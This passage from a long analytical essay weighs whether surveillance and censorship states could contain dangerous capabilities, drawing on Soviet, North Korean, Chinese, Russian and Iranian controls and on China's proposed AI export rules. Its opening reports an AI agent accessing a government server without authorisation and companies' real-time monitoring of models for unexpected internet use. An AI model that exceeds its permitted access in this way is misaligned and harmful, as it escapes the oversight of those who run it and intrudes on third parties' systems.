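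Total surveillance might still have worked, because a state can watch machines as well as people. The agent's requests reached a government server, and OpenAI's staff were able to find the breach in the company's records eight weeks later. OpenAI has since tried to shorten that delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records for similar intrusions into Australian sites and found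 none.

These are the companies' own accounts, and a warning within 48 hours still comes after the intrusion. But monitoring machines has some advantages over monitoring people. An operator can halt a program at once, whereas police have to travel. A false alarm also does less damage. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of a billion runs, the operator would have to pause a million programs, which is expensive but much better than detaining a million people. A company can therefore act on weaker evidence than a decent police force would.

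All this depends on an operator who is willing to look and to report what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches to the government was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. This should work on companies that want to do business in Australia, but it would do little about someone who runs a downloaded model on a private server in a country that doesn't cooperate.

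A worldwide Panopticon would at least record that person setting up the server and typing the first instruction. But the software would have to flag the instruction as dangerous, and a request to research medical spending looks harmless. The state would also have to monitor the server to catch what followed, and a single machine is much harder to find than a data centre.

### Letting everyone watch

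The science-fiction author David Brin proposed a different kind of surveillance in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to become so small and cheap that laws reserving them for the authorities would give people only an illusion of privacy. He wanted citizens to share the power to watch, so they could observe officials as well as each other. He thought people would still keep a core of privacy, because anyone who spied on others' intimate lives would risk being caught. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea a myth in 2008, a criticism Brin rejected. Schneier argued that it ignores differences in power. For example, a police officer can arrest a citizen he is watching, but a citizen watching the officer usually can't arrest him.

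Brin's proposal mainly addresses the abuse of surveillance, but extra watchers might also help to find attackers. Bostrom mentions a version in which the software sends each suspicious recording, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities receive it only if at least ten think it needs investigation. Suppose each viewer has a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 20 per cent chance of suspecting a real plotter. If they judge independently, at least ten will suspect about 3 per cent of innocent people and 99.8 per cent of real plotters. Viewers with quite poor judgement could cut the 8 million false alarms to about 225,000 and miss fewer than 20 of the 7,920 plotters. But reviewing the original alarms would take about 800 million viewings, and the method would work only if viewers found a plot at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary life.

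Openness also creates risks that matter more for mass-casualty weapons than for ordinary crime. Attackers could study a laboratory's guards as easily as citizens could study the police. Citizens who watched a recording of someone making a deadly germ might learn how to make one, and under premise 1 nobody could take that knowledge back. Bostrom's more restricted design would protect dangerous knowledge better by giving each decision-maker only the information needed for the decision, but it would give the public less of the power over officials that Brin wanted.

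## What closed states have and have not controlled

No government has built Bostrom's Panopticon, but several have tried to control what their citizens copy, send and read. Although they mostly targeted political ideas rather than weapons, their record is still the best evidence of what a state can do with information technology when courts and voters can't stop it, and of what it has to give up in return.

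### Soviet copying machines

In the early 1950s Vladimir Fridkin, a young Soviet scientist, built the country's first photocopier. His colleagues came by every day to copy articles from foreign journals. Two years later the KGB, the Soviet security service, took the machine away and had it smashed, because visitors might have used it to copy banned material. Western photocopiers arrived eventually, but the authorities locked them up. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Free the Dreaded Photocopier* (1989) reported that in October 1989 they were still behind double-locked, steel-covered doors, though the interior ministry now wanted to stop controlling them. By then more than 60,000 organisations had copying machines.

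Soviet readers who wanted banned writing had to copy it on typewriters, a practice known as *samizdat*, or "self-publishing". A typist put carbon paper between thin sheets, got perhaps five readable copies at a time, and hoped that some readers would type more. Six rounds of this would have turned one text into 15,625 copies (5⁶) if every reader had taken part, but few did, because typing a long book took weeks and distributing one could mean prison. Most Soviet citizens probably never held a samizdat text. The KGB also arrested the people involved, and from late 1972 it stopped the dissidents' main bulletin, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, for about a year and a half.

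The Soviet state did much worse at recalling a text that had left the country. In August 1973 the KGB seized a typescript of *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet prison camps, after interrogating a woman who had typed it for him. Solzhenitsyn had already sent a copy abroad on microfilm, and a Paris publisher released the book in December. Some small presses in the West existed to publish such texts. *Samizdat 1968* (Corti, 2018) describes several, including Karel van het Reve's Herzen Foundation in Amsterdam and the Chekhov Press, which the owner of an American department store chain helped to start. Western radio stations then read some of the texts to Soviet listeners.

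The controls therefore kept copying slow and dangerous for decades without ending it. They also hindered work the state wanted done, since Fridkin's colleagues had been using his copier to keep up with foreign science.

### Computers and the coup of August 1991

A personal computer with a printer can copy banned writing too, but the Soviet leadership wanted computers for economic growth. In 1985 it endorsed a plan to put as many as 10 million in schools over the next decade. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) predicted both technical and political problems. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the United States led by at least three years in memory devices and by more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The shortage of computers made the censors' job easier, but we can't attribute it all to censorship, because Soviet industry struggled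 to make good machines and CoCom restricted the supply of Western ones.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that cellular phones, fax machines and similar devices would help bring down the Soviet Union by ending its control over the flow of information. A Medley of Potpourri (2018), a blog that lists his predictions, adds that the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told him in 2005 that decentralised electronic communication "was a big factor" in fostering democracy there. Gorbachev made this remark in conversation, fourteen years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his own reforms are the main rival explanation.

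The coup attempt of August 1991 is a better test. A group of hardliners, among them the head of the KGB, detained Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. According to Slate (2016), the KGB cut off his personal phone line and then the local lines. It left alone Relcom, a small computer network with about 3,000 clients, many of them research institutes. Since 1990 Relcom had had a telephone link to Finland, through which its messages reached Usenet, the network that had carried PGP abroad. Some of Relcom's programmers were at a Moscow computer fair when the coup began, and their chief called them back to the office with their equipment.

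For two days they passed news between some 70 cities and out to the West. Press (1991), who worked with the network from the United States, quotes one message in *A Computer Network for Democracy and Development*: "I've seen the tanks with my own eyes." On the first evening, the state television news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying the plotters from the top of a tank, and foreign stations kept broadcasting in Russian. The claim in CIS 471 (2011), a blog, that the authorities had shut down all other Russian media is therefore overstated.

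Histories of the coup usually attribute its failure to the plotters and their armed forces. The plotters never arrested Yeltsin, and their commanders, including those of the KGB's special forces, did not storm his headquarters. Relcom may have encouraged resistance in other cities by spreading Yeltsin's appeals, but it's hard to argue that the coup would have succeeded without the network.

Kurzweil's claim is also weak because the state had loosened its controls before the technology spread. Gorbachev relaxed censorship from the mid-1980s, and the interior ministry itself chose to lift restrictions on photocopiers. The plotters could also have cut Relcom's telephone lines, as they had cut Gorbachev's. These events therefore don't show that the state's controls would have failed if it had used them.

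### North Korea

North Korea has never relaxed its controls in the same way. Ordinary computer users there connect to Kwangmyong, a national network with no public link to the internet. Only a small number of officials, researchers and foreigners can use the internet, and most people's phones can't call abroad.

The state also controls what devices can do. In 2015 the German researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess analyzed Red Star, North Korea's operating system. They found that it secretly marks documents and pictures with a code derived from the computer's hard disk, even if the user has only plugged in a USB stick that contains them. Each further computer adds its own code, so police who seize a file can work out whose machines it has passed through. The tablets that Grunow and Schiess examined later opened only files that carried a government signature or that the same tablet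 had created. They also took screenshots of the user's activity, which the user could view but not delete.

These measures make it harder for people to copy and share files the way Soviet readers copied and shared banned texts with typewriters. Smugglers still bring in South Korean dramas on memory cards and USB sticks, and people watch them on Chinese-made players that lack the checks. In 2022 the American non-profit Lumen published interviews with two escapees who had altered their North Korean phones to get round the controls.

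It is hard to measure how many North Koreans see smuggled media, because nobody can run an honest opinion poll there. In 2024 South Korea's unification ministry published the results of interviews with 6,351 defectors. About 83 per cent of those who left between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos at home. But most defectors are women, and most come from the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggling is easiest. People who have seen South Korean television may also be more inclined to leave. If people who watched foreign videos were five times as likely to leave as everyone else, 83 per cent among defectors would mean that about half of the population had watched them. If they were ten times as likely, it would mean about a third.

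The figure is out of date, though even a third would be a striking failure for such a strict state. North Korea sealed its border in 2020 and that December passed a law that allows years of hard labour for watching South Korean material and the death penalty for distributing it in quantity. Defections fell from more than 1,000 in 2019 to 63 in 2021, so researchers have few recent witnesses. The state may be blocking this material better than it used to, but the same measures would make it hard for researchers to tell.

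The economic cost of censorship is also uncertain. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per head in North Korea is about a thirtieth of the South's. Central planning and sanctions probably explain more of the gap than censorship does, though barely letting engineers use the internet is unlikely to help.

### China's Great Firewall

China wanted a modern economy as well as censorship, so it filters the internet instead of doing without it. When someone types a blocked site's name, its system, known as the Great Firewall, can return a false address so that the page never loads. It can also refuse all traffic to the site's real address, or examine the data passing through it for signs of a forbidden service, a technique called deep packet inspection. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad, which hides the site being visited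 but not always the use of a VPN. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* explains that many VPNs fail in China because of deep packet inspection. Those that work there disguise their traffic as something else.

The filter has obvious holes, and many Chinese people know about them. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment that partly tested whether people would use them if doing so were free. Chen and Yang gave a randomly chosen group of Beijing university students free tools for getting past the firewall and followed them for 18 months, starting in 2015. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, puts the sample at 1,400. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*, which describes an earlier draft, puts it at 1,800.

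Nearly half of the students who received only free access never used it, and hardly any of the others read blocked foreign news. Another group also got four months of encouragement, including quizzes that paid about $2.50 each and required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading a little after the payments stopped. According to a summary of the paper's figures by Lantern, which makes a tool for evading censorship, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than students who had only been given access. At the end, 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid $4.50 a month to keep the service.

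Reading the news moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 56th on a scale that combined all the measured outcomes, and made students more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of the government. But they passed on little of what they learned. Chen and Yang built a simple model that included the low demand for uncensored news and how little students shared, and concluded that Chinese censorship might survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

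Students at Beijing universities are not typical of China's population, and these students knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made some of them cautious. But caution doesn't easily explain why four months of encouragement had such a lasting effect. It seems more likely that most of them had never found out what they were missing. This evidence suggests that the firewall works largely because few people try to get around it.

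The Chinese government has been unwilling to block some websites for long. In January 2013 its firewall cut off GitHub, a site where programmers around the world share code. Chinese programmers protested, and access returned within days.

### Russia's war on messaging apps

Russia came late to this kind of control, after its citizens had grown used to foreign apps. In August 2025 it blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and over the following months it restricted the apps themselves. By 10 April 2026, 95 per cent of the monitoring project OONI's tests of Telegram on Russian networks showed signs of interference, and about 89 per cent did for WhatsApp and Signal, according to Centrum.cz's *Kreml odstřihl vlastní vojáky od Telegramu*. Russia also requires manufacturers to preinstall a state-backed rival called Max, which critics say can be used to track people. Its owner, VK, denies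 this.

On paper Telegram was almost unreachable, but estimates of its audience conflict. Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) reported in June that both apps had lost nearly half of their Russian audience. Kommersant's *Новый app развития* (2026) gives figures from the consultancy Digital Budget, which counts the people who open an app on an Android phone at least once a month. By that count, WhatsApp fell from 82 million users to 57.9 million between September 2025 and September 2026, while Telegram rose from 91 million to 114 million. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things, since someone who used to check Telegram all day and now opens it twice a week through a VPN is still a monthly user. Audience figures are also getting harder to check. Kommersant found in October that Mediascope, another measurement company, had hidden its statistics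 on messaging apps.

Russians have learned to get round the blocks. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) reports that they downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as in March 2025. The regulator has blocked hundreds of VPNs, but users keep finding new ones. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, claimed that 65 million Russians were opening it through a VPN every day, but nobody independent has confirmed this and he has an interest in a high number. Even loyal officials use VPNs, sources close to the Kremlin told Reuters, and some carry a second phone so that Max can't access what is on the first.

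Max has still grown to 109 million monthly users, according to VK figures reported in UA.News' *У рф заявили про залучення 140 мільйонів користувачів до шпигунського месенджера Max*. If that is roughly right, the state has put its own app on most people's phones without getting them to give up the others. That may be enough for a government that wants to watch ordinary conversations.

Top10VPN estimates that blocks and shutdowns cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, or about half a per cent of its annual output. The estimate comes from a formula based on national economic indicators, not from companies' accounts. About $3.7 billion of the total is a rough figure for a single measure, which let only the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. Top10VPN is a VPN review business that campaigns against shutdowns, so it has more reason to overstate the cost than to understate it. Other economic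 harm is easier to observe. When Russian sites began to block visitors who were using a VPN, traffic to Wildberries, a Russian online marketplace similar to Amazon, fell by 10 per cent. When Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the internet company Yandex in the autumn, shopping and taxi apps failed in major cities. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* argues that an inward-looking network had left Russians with few alternatives.

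### Iran's 88 days offline

Iran went much further, cutting most of the country off from the internet for two weeks in January 2026, during mass protests in which the security forces killed thousands of people. It cut access again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and did not begin to restore it until 26 May. According to the monitoring group NetBlocks, connectivity stayed between 1 and 2 per cent of capacity for weeks, compared with 90 to 100 per cent before the protests, and the group's founder called the blackout the most severe it had ever tracked (Mint, *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran's economy*, 2026).

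Iran's internet blackout during the January crackdown is the strongest evidence that governments can control decentralised communication. Iran's international traffic passes through a few gateways and operators that the state controls, so the government can shut it down with an order to a handful of companies. The blackout cut off tens of millions of people, whereas the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup neglected to cut off the Relcom computer network. The crackdown ended the protests, although the shooting probably mattered more than the blackout.

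Some traffic got through because the government allowed it to. Favoured institutions and individuals stayed connected, and a paid scheme called Internet Pro later let business owners and academics buy access. Others paid high prices for VPN connections. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) includes a post from a user who recalled switching a VPN on for a minute at a time to make five gigabytes last. People with smuggled terminals for Starlink, the American satellite service, could bypass the gateways. In January the state jammed the signals, and in some areas up to 80 per cent of the data was lost, according to Philenews' *Ιράν* (2026). Jamming can make connections too unreliable for sending video or organising a crowd, even if it doesn't cut all of them.

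Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said in September that if Starlink became common, the government would have to cut off the electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut off the internet. He may have been trying to scare people out of buying terminals, and a battery-powered terminal would keep working without grid electricity. But he was right that the blackout depended on equipment the state controlled.

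The blackout cost an estimated $1.8 billion over its first 48 days, or $37.5 million a day, according to NetBlocks figures reported in Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026). The communications minister put the loss to the core of the digital economy at a similar $35 million a day. A representative of Iran's Chamber of Commerce added $70 million to $80 million a day in indirect losses, in Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Obustava interneta dodatno otežava život Irancima usred rata*. At those rates, 88 days would have cost between $3 billion and $11 billion. The war was damaging the economy at the same time, so these figures are rough.

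### Shutting off a network to stop an attack

Most of these controls aim at opinions and conversations, but officials say Russia's mobile internet shutdowns are meant to stop weapons. A drone with a SIM card can use the mobile network to communicate and improve its navigation. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian airfields, and Russian officials say it controlled them over mobile networks. Since then the shutdowns have spread across the country. By November 2026 they affected 60 to 70 regions a day, according to UA.News' *In Buryatia, mobile internet will be blocked*, and the head of Buryatia, about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine, said restrictions there would last until the war ended.

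The shutdowns have not stopped the attacks. Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down more than 43,000 drones in the summer of 2026, compared with 7,700 the summer before, according to UA.News' *Retaliatory Strikes* (2026). The shutdowns may still have helped, since Ukraine was launching far more drones and might otherwise have hit more targets. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian lawyer who opposes the shutdowns, accepts that they reduce attacks "to some extent". But he told Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*, that drones can also use satellite navigation and radio links. Ukraine can therefore still attack when mobile internet is off, and the shutdowns stop some Russians from receiving air-raid warnings on their phones.

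Ukraine is a state at war, with far more resources than a terrorist group, so a lone attacker might find it harder to switch to another method. The example still shows that a shutdown has to meet a higher standard when the aim is to stop an attack. Keeping 95 per cent of people off a banned website would satisfy a censor, but an air force that stopped 95 per cent of 43,000 drones would still let 2,150 through.

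### Why successful censorship proves little about weapons

A censor can ignore the people who get round the controls as long as they are few and keep to themselves. Chen and Yang's study of students suggests that most people don't try very hard to reach censored material, but someone who wants to kill on a large scale would try harder.

Political censorship works less well on people who search for banned material, as attackers do. Suppose a country of 1.4 billion people has 1,400 would-be mass killers, or one in a million, and its censors keep a dangerous file from 99 per cent of the population. If the killers are no more persistent than anyone else, 14 of them get the file. If half of them are persistent enough to get around the censorship, 700 do. The censors' overall success rate is 99 per cent in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how many killers have the file.

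States also weaken their controls by exempting people whose work they need. Soviet institutes had photocopiers, Iran sold internet access to academics during the blackout, and China restored its programmers' access to GitHub. But scientists and programmers are also the citizens most able to misuse a dangerous capability. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender was a scientist in a government laboratory.

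### Whether closed networks keep attackers ignorant

A leaky closed network still takes away much of what an attacker needs in order to learn, such as videos, forums, code and advice from strangers. In the example above, keeping the file from 700 of 1,400 people is worth doing, and some of the other 700 would give up or ask the wrong person for help, as with piracy blocks. A country that cut itself off as thoroughly as North Korea might reduce N, the number of people with the capability, to a small group of officials and specialists.

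The evidence for this reply is thin, because nobody has measured how much worse would-be attackers do without the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest, but everyone in it had internet access. Participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and China blocks YouTube. But China has its own large video sites, where people can learn laboratory techniques, and its companies publish some of the world's best open-weight AI models. The firewall is designed to keep out foreign news and criticism of the government, and a state that wants a strong technology industry can't reasonably keep out technical knowledge too.

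A blackout like Iran's would be a more serious obstacle for a while. A leading open-weight model takes up roughly one terabyte, so downloading it with five-gigabyte VPN packages would have required about 200 of them. But anyone who had downloaded the model before 28 February could have kept using it throughout the 88-day blackout, and a smuggler could have brought it over the border on a portable drive.

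The absence of attacks is also hard to interpret. No North Korean citizen is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with a home-made weapon or a large cyberattack against the government's wishes. We would expect much the same whether or not closure worked, because such attacks are rare everywhere and North Korea would probably conceal one. In November 2024, a man in Zhuhai, China, drove a car into a crowd and killed 35 people. He might have used a deadlier method if he had known how, but attackers in countries with an open internet also use cars.

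Closed states are also vulnerable to attacks from outside. WannaCry reached tens of thousands of Chinese institutions despite the country's firewall. North Koreans were probably about as safe from it as anyone, since hardly any of their computers were connected to the internet. But according to the American government, North Korea's rulers released it. They had kept such tools from nearly all of their citizens while training a select few to use them.

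## Why a state with total power can still fail

More power doesn't necessarily make a state better at containment. A totalitarian government can search any house, but it still needs a working economy, honest reports from its officials, and staff who don't sell its secrets. It may build the weapons it wants to keep from others, or give its citizens a reason to use them, and it has no authority outside its borders. Democracies have some of these weaknesses too, and those are problems with states in general rather than with total power.

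### The networks an economy needs

In 1985 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that communist governments would fall further behind economically if they stifled new information technology and would lose control if they let it in. Christopher Kedzie, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, later called this the "dictator's dilemma". Using figures from the early 1990s, he found that a country's access to email networks was a better predictor of how democratic it was than its income or schooling.

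Kedzie's result doesn't show that networks caused democracy, since free countries may simply have let more people connect. China now has more than a billion internet users, and the Communist Party is still in power. So far, the party has escaped the dilemma of choosing between a closed network and an open one by filtering the network.

Filtering is less useful to a government that wants to stop a weapon, because the government has to exempt the engineers and biologists whose work it needs. It could still close the networks and accept the economic loss. Suppose closure costs 5 per cent of output every year and would prevent a disaster that halves output for ten years, which is roughly Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation. The disaster would cost five years' output, so closure pays for itself only if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent a year. If closure costs 0.5 per cent of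 output, as Russia's blocks and shutdowns did by one estimate, the chance has to be above only 0.1 per cent a year. Counting deaths as well as lost output would lower both percentages.

Economic dependence therefore makes a government reluctant to close its networks, though it still can. The reluctance is strongest before the first attack, when the economic losses are certain but the danger is still theoretical. Democracies have the same problem, and it is probably worse for them because companies that lose money can sue, lobby and support the opposition.

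### What fear hides from the ruler

The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for a different problem in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they say about him, so he can't tell his supporters from people who are pretending. Wintrobe's dictator responds by punishing disloyalty and also buying loyalty, for example with well-paid posts. This problem is much older than the one Shultz and Kedzie described, which came with modern communications, and banning computers would not solve it.

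Fear also makes subordinates hide failure. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real harvest was about 200 million. It then took grain from the villages as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people starved over the next few years.

An official who has lost a vial of anthrax has the same incentive to keep quiet. Suppose the news must pass through five ranks to reach the ruler, and each rank has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on. The ruler learns of roughly 59 per cent of such losses. If fear lowers the chance to 60 per cent at each rank, he learns of roughly 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest amount of fear at each rank can keep most bad news from the ruler.

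Some evidence suggests that distortion is common. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that reported growth of 5 per cent would really be 3.7 per cent. But this may only mean that rulers lie to the public, not that anyone has deceived the rulers.

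Rulers can also get around the problem by sending their own inspectors or letting people complain about local officials. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online and mainly removed posts that might lead people to act together. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, told the leaders frankly that people were discontented, but the leaders still fell from power.

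Officials in democracies also bury embarrassing reports, but they are less likely to go to prison for delivering one, and a journalist or a court may uncover the ones they bury. Of the weaknesses considered here, bad information is probably the one that total power worsens most.

### Surveillance data in the wrong hands

A state that watches everyone has to store the data it collects, and that data can leak. In June 2022 an anonymous seller offered what they said were Shanghai police records on a billion people for ten bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. Reporters phoned some of the people listed in a sample and confirmed their details. Security researchers found that a page giving access to the database had been on the open internet without a password for more than a year. The Chinese government has never publicly confirmed the breach.

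In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred internal files from I-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign governments and dissidents for China's police and intelligence agencies. The files included lists of targets, price lists and conversations in which employees complained about their pay. Many people suspected a disgruntled employee, but nobody has shown who did it.

The largest leak of the Great Firewall's internal documents came on 11 September 2025, when the hacker collective Enlace Hacktivista published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, whose chief scientist is known as the father of the firewall, and from MESA, a state research laboratory that works with Geedge. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes source code, work logs and internal messages, and lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the customers. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese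 company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge used a licensing program from a subsidiary of the French company Thales to cut off customers whose subscriptions had run out. Thales replied that Geedge's software doesn't need its program to work. Geedge failed to stop outsiders from copying its source code, even though it took steps to limit how long customers could use the software.

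Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (*Geedge Cases*, 2026) extracted 6.9 million working web addresses from the files and tested them from China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked addresses that were missing from the two lists researchers normally use. The files also contained tools for finding VPN servers, which VPN designers would like to study. Sheffey and colleagues thank an anonymous source, who may have been an insider or a hacker.

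The Cyber Partisans, an anonymous group of computer specialists who oppose President Lukashenko of Belarus, broke into interior ministry databases in 2021 with help from former police officers. They took passport records and recordings of phone calls the police had tapped. In January 2022 they disrupted the state railway's computers, hoping to slow the Russian troops gathering to invade Ukraine. They also claimed part of the credit for an attack in July 2025 that made the Russian airline Aeroflot cancel dozens of flights.

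None of these breaches ended the control that the data supported. Lukashenko is still president and the firewall still works. A leak from Bostrom's Panopticon could be much worse than a leak from an ordinary censor, because a stolen recording might teach someone to make a weapon. The system might need about nine million officers to review its alerts. If one in 100,000 leaked something each year, there would be 90 leaks a year, and nobody could retrieve the leaked material.

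Democracies leak too, and sometimes on a larger scale. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013, and the agency later lost control of its hacking tool EternalBlue. In 2024 Chinese hackers reportedly got into the systems that American telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A totalitarian state differs in how much data it collects and how many people have to handle that data. It can punish leakers more harshly, but it also has more employees with a reason to hate it.

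### When the state is the source

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes.

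In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief when the release happened, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* of where the victims had been that day. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind from the laboratory.

The Soviet state easily kept anthrax weapons out of its citizens' hands, but it failed to protect citizens from those weapons because it made them itself and then hid an accidental release from the doctors treating the victims. The weapons programme also trained thousands of people in skills that Aum Shinrikyo would have paid for. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other governments funded civilian research to keep these scientists from selling what they knew.

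Anthrax accidents also happen in democracies. In 2015 the American Defense Department admitted that an Army laboratory in Utah had for about a decade been sending out live anthrax spores that were supposed to be dead. A private laboratory in Maryland noticed and reported it, nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the department published a review two months later. Other people could respond sooner than they could after Sverdlovsk, where the truth took thirteen years to come out. Secrecy also made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat on the treaty.

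China censors foreign news, but its companies give away some of the world's best AI models. This has mostly been government policy rather than a failure of control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and argues that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

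It began to do so on 16 October, when two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights and other core technology if the model passed any one of three tests:

- training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
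- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, but four had passed the second. The top-ten test could cover many more models, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. The draft would also ban outright the export of some technologies, including AI that generates malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

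China's commerce ministry justified its draft AI export curbs by citing the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would use the technology to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. But the ministry also promised streamlined procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, because the draft doesn't treat such use as an export, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

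The controls wouldn't cover anything already public, so they don't challenge premise 1. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to release new models before the rules become final. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal, although the comment period had ended on 15 November. For now, exporters only have to register the listed technologies with the government, a requirement which took effect immediately. A social media account linked to state television said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly.

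Some companies have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

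The Chinese government chose to allow open models and may stop allowing them, so they are only weak evidence that a determined state would fail at containment. They better support the claim that a state with the power to stop something may not want to until it has spread. American companies also publish weights, and no American censor would have stopped them.

### Whether repression creates attackers

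Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes about global risks, argues that harsh rule increases the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he names the idea after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie watches Red Guards beat her father to death. The military later recruits her to a secret radio base for her knowledge of astrophysics. When she picks up a message from an alien civilisation, she invites the aliens to invade.

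Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. Surveillance meant to stop them could then produce more of them, which would seem to justify more surveillance. His main illustration is a novel, and he offers no data. Even in the novel, the chief ally of the character Ye is an American billionaire who was turned against humanity by extreme environmentalism rather than totalitarianism.

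Research on terrorism gives the idea some support. James Walsh and James Piazza (2010) found that states suffer more terrorist attacks when they torture, imprison and kill their political opponents. Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) studied Israel's dealings with Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Attacks tended to fall after conciliatory measures, while repressive measures made no difference or were followed by more attacks.

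But Alberto Abadie (2006) found that the risk of terrorism was highest in countries with moderate political freedom, and lower in free countries and very repressive ones. Perhaps moderate repression angers people without stopping them, while severe repression angers them but also stops them. Censorship may also hide some of the attacks in the most repressive countries. All three studies concern ordinary terrorism, which usually has a political aim, so they are weak evidence about people who want to end civilisation. Aum Shinrikyo, the clearest real example of such a group, grew up in democratic Japan.

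Total surveillance could still reduce the risk of devastation even if Ćirković is right that repression creates more attackers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If so, doubling the residual would add only a little risk. And if surveillance stopped 99 in 100 attempts, repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by a hundred to cancel the benefit.

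That comparison treats all attackers alike, but Ye Wenjie isn't an ordinary citizen. She can do what she does because the state that ruined her life also needs her expertise. When only a few hundred specialists have a dangerous capability, one embittered person among them matters a great deal. A totalitarian state has the power to screen these specialists thoroughly, as Bostrom suggests, but because of Wintrobe's dilemma it may have trouble telling which of them hate it.

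### What rivals build across the border

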